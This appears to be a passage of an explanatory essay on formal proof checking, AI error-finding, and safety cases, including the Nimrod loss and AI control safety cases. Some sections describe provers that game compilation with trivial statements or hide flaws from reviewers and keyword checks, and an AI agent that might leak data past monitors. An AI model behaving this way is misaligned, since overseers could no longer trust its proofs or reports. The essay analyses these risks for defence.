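The authors repaired the result by adding some technical assumptions and the premise that the two groups would respond alike on average even among people facing the same extreme conditions. The theorem is now proved in Lean. But anyone who uses the method has to defend the new premise with knowledge of how people came to be treated, and they cannot test it directly because W is unobserved.

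The review also made explicit 94 readings of this one paper, such as whether an inequality holds for every value of a variable. One of the other two papers passed, with all twelve results proved as printed. In the other, 15 of 29 results needed revision, and two minor ones were false and could not be repaired without abandoning the claim.

Authors are the best judges of what they meant, but they also have an interest in their theorems being true. If one reading makes a theorem true and another makes it false, an author may wrongly remember having meant the first. Other readers can still compare the revised paper with the original, since PaperFormalizer marks every change.

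### Finding errors without Lean

PaperFormalizer's reviewer found that counterexample before any agent had written Lean code, which raises the question of how much formalization adds to a careful reading by AI. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a system that works entirely in ordinary mathematical language.

The system looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each half and quarter of it. A separate step then examines each suspected error 16 times to decide whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. This step is meant to remove false reports of errors like those in the AI audit of astrophysics papers.

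The new system is meant to save experts' time without discarding many correct proofs. On research-level problems, with at most 5% of correct proofs wrongly rejected, it rejected 58% of the incorrect ones, compared with 36% for a simple vote among repeated AI judgements. If one proof in 20 is correct, an expert would have to read about 14 proofs to find each correct one after the vote, compared with about 9 after using the new system.

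Nie and colleagues also ran the system on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions still held after correction. An AI reader can report a mistake in the paper's own terms, without translating the paper into a formal language, which might distort its meaning.

But the system also let through 42% of the incorrect research-level proofs. The models in that test were deliberately weak, and stronger ones would do better, but even they could miss a mistake. For a long proof, it makes sense to have AI look for errors first and then to formalize whatever passes. Lean can then rule out errors in the remaining steps, provided somebody checks that the formal statement matches the paper.

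### When the prover has a reason to cheat

A prover might also mislead readers on purpose, or because its training rewarded it for getting code accepted. Meadows and colleagues tested a small model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, on physics problems. Its code compiled on the first attempt for 51.5% of them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.1. But an AI judge found that only 10.5% of Kimina's translations preserved the original logic, compared with 76.5% of GPT-5.1's. Meadows and colleagues concluded that Kimina was exploiting shortcuts. Trivial statements are easier to compile, so this could happen without any intent to deceive.

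Developers try to prevent such shortcuts. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions telling an agent not to weaken a claim, add hypotheses or build the conclusion into a definition. They add that an honest gap, marked `sorry`, "is worth more than a dishonest theorem". The project in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) searches its code for words such as "bridge", "residual" and "assumptions", which can indicate that an agent has assumed what it should have proved. These measures help with a careless agent, but a dishonest one could ignore the instructions and choose different names.

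Spot checks are also less useful when the prover may be dishonest. If one of the 39 auction declarations were wrong, a reviewer who read ten at random would have about a 26% chance of finding it. When mistakes are accidental, ten correct declarations are some evidence about the other 29, but a dishonest prover could put the flaw where reviewers seldom look, such as in the shared library's definition of convexity. An AI judge that sees the name `JensenConvex` might also assume that the definition matches it. Replacing names with meaningless labels before the judge reads the code would make this trick harder.

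A stronger defence is for the reader to write the statement and its definitions, and use Lean's `comparator` program to check that the prover has proved that statement with those definitions. The prover can then cheat only by exploiting a bug in the kernel or a mistake in the reader's file.

Even an honest prover is good at finding such mistakes if it is powerful. If the reader lets K depend on m in the simulation theorem, the proof takes one line, while the intended theorem needs a real argument. A program that searches for any valid proof will probably find the short one first. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, although a dishonest prover could make the proof longer to hide the mistake.

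## Safety cases: reviewing inference and evidence separately

Many industries require engineers to produce a safety case before putting a system such as an aircraft, a railway or a nuclear plant into service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have debated for years whether a computer should check the argument so that reviewers can concentrate on the evidence. People would still have to judge the evidence, just as they still have to find out whether a theorem's hypotheses are true when they leave the proof to a machine.

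### A small safety case

*MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, gives an example whose top claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. One of the claims supporting it is that all the operating aircrew are competent, and this claim has three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| All aircrew are qualified, or are learning from qualified instructors | Instructors' certificates and training records |
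| All aircrew have flown enough recently | Logbooks and the squadron's tracking tool |
| Somebody regularly assesses all aircrew | Orders requiring the assessments, and reports of check flights |

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, distinguishes two kinds of step in such arguments (Rushby 2017). An evidential step goes from evidence to a subclaim, such as from logbooks to the subclaim that the pilots have flown recently. Reviewers weigh the evidence as a whole, so a good tracking tool can make up for a patchy logbook. A reasoning step goes from subclaims to a claim and needs all of them, so excellent logbooks can't make up for unqualified pilots.

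A logic check would find a fault in this reasoning step. The manual recommends the weaker first subclaim in the table, rather than "all aircrew are qualified", because trainees fly too. A trainee with a good instructor may not be competent yet, so the claim that all aircrew are competent does not follow. The third subclaim has a similar gap, because a pilot can take an assessment and fail it. A proof assistant would accept the step only after somebody weakened the claim or added premises, such as that an instructor can always take over from a trainee in time. It could not check whether the logbooks are accurate or determine how much recent flying is enough.

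### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, argued that there are only two kinds of reason to doubt a safety case: logic doubt, which is about the reasoning, and epistemic doubt, which is about our knowledge of the system and its surroundings, including whether engineers have found all the hazards. He proposed writing the skeleton of the whole argument in a formal language, so that a machine could largely eliminate logic doubt and people could concentrate on epistemic doubt.

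Much of a safety case can't be reduced to axioms. Rushby suggested handling those parts with a proof rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. The machine then tracks which conclusions depend on which expert judgements. A reviewer can also remove an assumption, rerun the proof and see what fails, as in assumption accounting.

Rushby wanted engineers to break long expert justifications into smaller pieces and to state what they know as simple limits. A safety argument may well need a car's longest stopping distance, but a simulation of the brakes gives this only indirectly. The simulation calculates the exact deceleration in given circumstances, which is more than the argument needs. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second has to stop within 60 metres. At a constant deceleration a, it travels 30²/(2a) metres before stopping, so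 it stops in time if its deceleration never falls below 7.5 metres per second squared. A reviewer can ask a brake engineer whether that holds on a wet road with worn tyres, without having to trust every equation in the simulation.

This applies the narrowing view to safety engineering. Rushby called his proposals speculative and suggested trying them to see if they worked. He expected it to be much harder to show that engineers' knowledge is complete than that it is correct. He also reported that every software-related incident in commercial aircraft had started with faulty system requirements or a mismatch between the system requirements and the software requirements. A logic check could reveal a mismatch if engineers had formalized both sets of requirements, but it would accept a faulty requirement as a premise.

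### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

In later slides, Rushby (2016) wrote that we cannot expect an assurance case, which can cover properties such as security as well as safety, to prove its claim, because the world is uncertain and our knowledge of it is incomplete. To deal with this, Robin Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a method called Assurance 2.0 in 2020. Engineers using it try to make every reasoning step logically valid. If a step needs something extra to be valid, they state it as a side claim and defend it. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then in the evidential steps.

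Engineers using the method also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. In the aircrew example, one defeater is that a logbook shows how many hours somebody flew but not whether they practised for emergencies. The engineers can refute a defeater with more evidence, change the argument, or leave the defeater on record as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is acceptable.

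Defeaters show which objections the authors considered, which a bare list of premises doesn't, so a reviewer can start from the authors' own doubts. They help less with completeness, because they include only doubts that somebody thought of. Software can confirm that every defeater has an answer, but a person has to judge whether the answer is any good.

### Graydon's search for evidence of benefit

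Patrick Graydon was more sceptical about formal logic in safety cases. For *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), he searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalize safety or security arguments, picked out 72 papers by title and abstract, and kept 20 after reading them. Eleven proposed writing all or part of an argument's content in symbolic logic. Others proposed formalizing only the layout of engineers' diagrams, or adding searchable labels.

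None of the papers gave substantial evidence that formalizing an argument helps, or even that safety cases have a problem that formalization could solve. Graydon found that only Rushby openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing. Graydon selected the papers alone and read only the first sixty results of long searches, so he may have missed some, but he is unlikely to have missed a well-known success.

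Graydon also doubted that formal logic removes the uncertainty that matters. Most safety arguments contain a step like this: engineers searched for hazards properly, and they have controlled every hazard they found, so they have controlled every hazard. An accident caused by an overlooked hazard would show that the conclusion was false even though both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "engineers have found every hazard" makes the step valid, but Graydon points out that this moves the uncertainty into the premise. The new premise is at least easier to challenge, because a single overlooked hazard refutes it.

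Graydon's best-known example is an argument that a computer accepts: the Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers, so the Desert Bank is next to a river. The computer treats "bank" as one symbol, although the word has two meanings. Graydon concludes that people need to review more than the informal parts of such an argument.

If "bank" means the edge of a river, the first premise is false, and if it means a company that lends money, the second is false. A reviewer who checked both premises against one written definition would notice the mistake. Douglas's dictionary for the Seiberg–Witten solution served this purpose. But if a finance expert reviewed the first premise and a geographer the second, each might approve a sentence that was true in their own sense of the word. Splitting an argument into a short list of premises makes it tempting to assign them to different reviewers.

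Another of Graydon's examples is a measurement of a program's running time, made on the assumption that nothing interrupts the program. The assumption is false for the real system, but this may not matter if another part of the argument allows for interruptions. A reviewer can't judge the premise without seeing how the argument uses it, and so can't review premises and inference entirely separately.

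Formal logic also has drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use safety cases too, and many of them can't read symbolic logic. If the notation leads these readers to make dangerous mistakes that outnumber those the checker catches, formalization makes the system less safe.

### The experiments he wanted

Graydon proposed to measure five things:

- how many purely logical mistakes human reviewers miss, and how much time they save if a machine looks for such mistakes;
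- how long it takes to formalize an argument;
- how quickly and accurately people from different professions read the formal version;
- whether software that fills in standard argument templates prevents mistakes;
- whether assessors who use formal tools judge evidence faster and agree with each other more.

All five need only volunteers, a few sample arguments and a control group. Later researchers have mostly built tools instead. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed automating part of the review because manual reviews require expensive expertise. Torin Viger and colleagues at the University of Toronto developed ForeMoSt, which uses Lean to check reasoning steps in safety cases, and tried it on examples from the research literature. This shows that Lean can check such steps, but we would need a comparison with ordinary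 reviewers to know whether it makes systems safer.

This criticism also applies to the existing standards for safety-critical software. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether those standards work, or even what "work" would mean.

### Forty-five mistakes in three safety cases

Only one of the 20 papers cited any data on how often safety arguments go wrong, and those data came from Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them independently read three real safety cases and agreed on a list of fallacies. They found 29 in the case for a European plan to fly aircraft closer together vertically, 14 in a preliminary argument for the safety of all European airspace, and 2 in the case for a Swiss store for radioactive waste.

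The last column of the table shows how a proof assistant would probably respond if somebody formalized the argument as written.

| Fallacy | Number | Response of a proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that don't support the claim | 16 | Rejects the step until somebody adds a premise |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 | Accepts it |
| Irrelevant material | 5 | Accepts it, though deleting premises would show that it isn't needed |
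| Missing key evidence | 5 | Depends on whether the evidence supports a step or a premise |
| Generalizing from too few cases | 4 | Rejects the step until somebody adds a premise |
| Wrong conclusion from the evidence | 3 | Rejects the step until somebody adds a premise |
| Assuming the whole is safe because each part is | 2 | Rejects the step until somebody adds a premise |

Graydon observed that none of these is strictly a formal fallacy, one that can be identified from the argument's form alone. So a logic checker that looked only for formal fallacies would have caught none of the 45. But a proof assistant also rejects steps with gaps, and according to the table, at least 25 of the fallacies are gaps.

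For example, the airspace argument inferred that the whole airspace was safe because each region was. A proof assistant would reject this inference until an engineer added the premise that safe regions make a safe whole. An air traffic controller could then object that the danger is greatest when one controller hands an aircraft to another. The plan for closer flying gave four statements to support its claim that there was enough evidence for the design of the pilots' training, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. A proof assistant would have required the missing link as a premise, which a pilot or instructor could then judge.

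However, an engineer could add such a premise without thinking about it, and the proof assistant would then accept the argument. Formalization turns these gaps into explicit premises, which helps only if someone qualified reads them.

The sample was only three safety cases, two of them preliminary, and Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that people without expert knowledge could analyse. Fifteen of the 16 instances in the table's first row were repetitions of one inference, so there were only about 31 different mistakes. Greenwell and colleagues studied the arguments, not the systems, so the figures don't show that any of the mistakes made flying or storing waste more dangerous.

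Of the 45 fallacies, one reviewer flagged 27 and the other 26, with only 8 flagged by both. Part of the difference arose because one of them stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. Still, they found entirely different examples of ambiguous language in the plan for closer flying, so each probably missed real mistakes, and there may be others that both missed. This supports Rushby's worry that human review is unreliable, but his logic checker couldn't detect ambiguity either.

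### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped, probably during mid-air refuelling, and touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

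The safety case was a simple derivation: engineers have identified the hazards, and each one is under control or tolerable, so the aircraft is acceptably safe. The risk of fire from the hot pipe was listed as hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At meetings in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished the work.

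A proof assistant would have rejected the argument at that stage, because the argument needed a premise about every hazard and many of those premises were missing. An open hazard is like the placeholder `sorry` in a Lean proof. The gap was also obvious to anyone who read the reports, but QinetiQ approved the work without reading them, and the Ministry's team didn't read them carefully.

The team then rated H73 "Tolerable", which filled the gap for that hazard. According to Army Technology, the team's former leader later said they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher. Once every hazard had such a rating, the derivation would have been valid and a proof assistant would have accepted it, even though the premise about H73 was false.

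The evidence against that premise was strong. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes pipes at 400 degrees close to fuel, a history of leaks, and no system to put out a fire in that compartment. A hot-air duct in another Nimrod had ruptured in 2004. The false premise reflected a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But that record was weaker evidence of safety because the aircraft was ageing and the RAF had begun to use it more heavily in the late 1990s.

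Rushby mentions the Nimrod disaster as a reason to doubt whether people can reliably review large safety cases. The disaster supports his claim that epistemic doubt is the main challenge, but it also gives reason to question whether reviewers would use the time saved by machine checking to examine the premises. The Nimrod's reviewers did not even take the time to read the reports.

Haddon-Cave's remedies were mostly organizational. He recommended that the armed forces write short, readable documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Few of the staff at the Nimrods' base had known that the safety case existed. He also warned that complicated diagrams of arguments can give false comfort. A formal proof could have the same effect.

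### Safety cases for advanced AI

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to advanced AI systems, whose behaviour is harder to predict than a physical fault. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. They assume the agent may be untrustworthy and argue that monitoring and other controls would stop it from leaking information. The main evidence comes from a test in which a red team, people playing the attacker, builds models that try to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems.

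The argument depends on three premises: the red team got the models to steal as effectively as they could, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from the test results to the real risk. The step from these premises to the conclusion is short, so checking it by machine would save little work. Judging whether the red team missed a better attack is much harder. The aircrew manual has a similar premise, that somebody has identified all credible hazards, but a physical hazard such as a hot pipe can't search for weaknesses in the safety case, whereas a model might.

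In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence in the argument, but trying to do so improved the argument. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

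In a 2025 report, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the risk of sabotage by a real model, Claude Opus 4. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible, mainly because it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic wrote the argument in ordinary prose. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it and agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

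Formal proof has a larger role in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues. Their hypothetical AI system does research for an AI company, which trains it through debates in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. The safety argument has four main claims:

1. The system has become good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
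3. It will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The second claim is partly mathematical, because it depends on whether honesty is a winning strategy under the rules of the debate. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already published a Lean proof of a similar result for an earlier set of rules. The proof assumes, among other things, that small changes in the human judgements used to settle a debate only slightly affect the result. A reviewer can rely on Lean for the mathematics of that earlier version, but has to decide whether that assumption holds. The theorem is also about the best possible strategies, so the company would need evidence from training that its system plays well enough for the theorem to be relevant.
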